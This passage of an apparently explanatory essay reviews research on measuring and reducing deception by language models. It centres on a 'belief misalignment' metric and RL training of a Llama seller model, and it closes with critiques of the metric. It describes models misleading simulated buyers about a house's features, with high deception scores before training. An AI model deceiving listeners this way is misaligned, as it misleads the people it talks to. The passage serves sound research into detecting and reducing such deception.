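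Another objection was that the two AIs must differ only by a known piece of evidence. Designers could use an earlier copy of the first AI as the second, but no suitable copy would exist if the AI had learned other necessary things since processing the evidence. Armstrong considered this objection less serious. A third critic argued that the first AI might teach the person a compressed list of answers instead of the subject. Armstrong replied that the list would have to fit in a human mind, where understanding helps. His reply is plausible for a broad exam, but less so for a narrow one, where a few memorised rules might be enough.

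### Training against false beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model on the listener's resulting beliefs, with the truth as the target. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house that has a list of features. The researchers wrote down the true features, $\phi$, as zeros and ones, and used a language model to estimate the buyer's belief in each one from the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

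$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i|\phi_i-b_i^{\text{after}}| - \sum_i|\phi_i-b_i^{\text{before}}|\Big)$$

where $b_i$ is the buyer's belief in feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of messages the seller sends. Suppose the house has no garage, and two messages raise the buyer's belief in a garage from 0.5 to 0.9. If nothing else changes, the misalignment before rescaling is 0.2. If the seller takes four messages to produce the same belief, it is only 0.1, so a wordier seller looks less deceptive.

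Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.788) than with how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction (0.738) or with the share of messages a language model judged deceptive (0.672). With 60 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over the next-best measure is uncertain. The study still gives some support for judging deception by what the listener ends up believing.

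Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep misalignment low in the house task. Its misalignment score was 0.11, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. It scored 0.40 on the seller's task, compared with 0.53 for the standard version, so the honesty seems to have made it less persuasive. Telling models to be truthful was less reliable here than in the conspiracy experiments. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75 for misalignment with such an instruction and 0.67 without it. The buyers were also language models, so the trained seller may partly have learned to suit simulated buyers.

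Like belief matching, the measure rewards a lie that moves the buyer closer to the truth. It compares the buyer's beliefs with the actual house rather than the seller's credences, which works because the researchers told the seller the true features. If the seller were unsure, the measure would reward making the buyer certain, for the same reason that averaging total variation over sampled outcomes does. To use the measure for belief matching, designers would have to replace each true feature with the model's frozen credence in it.
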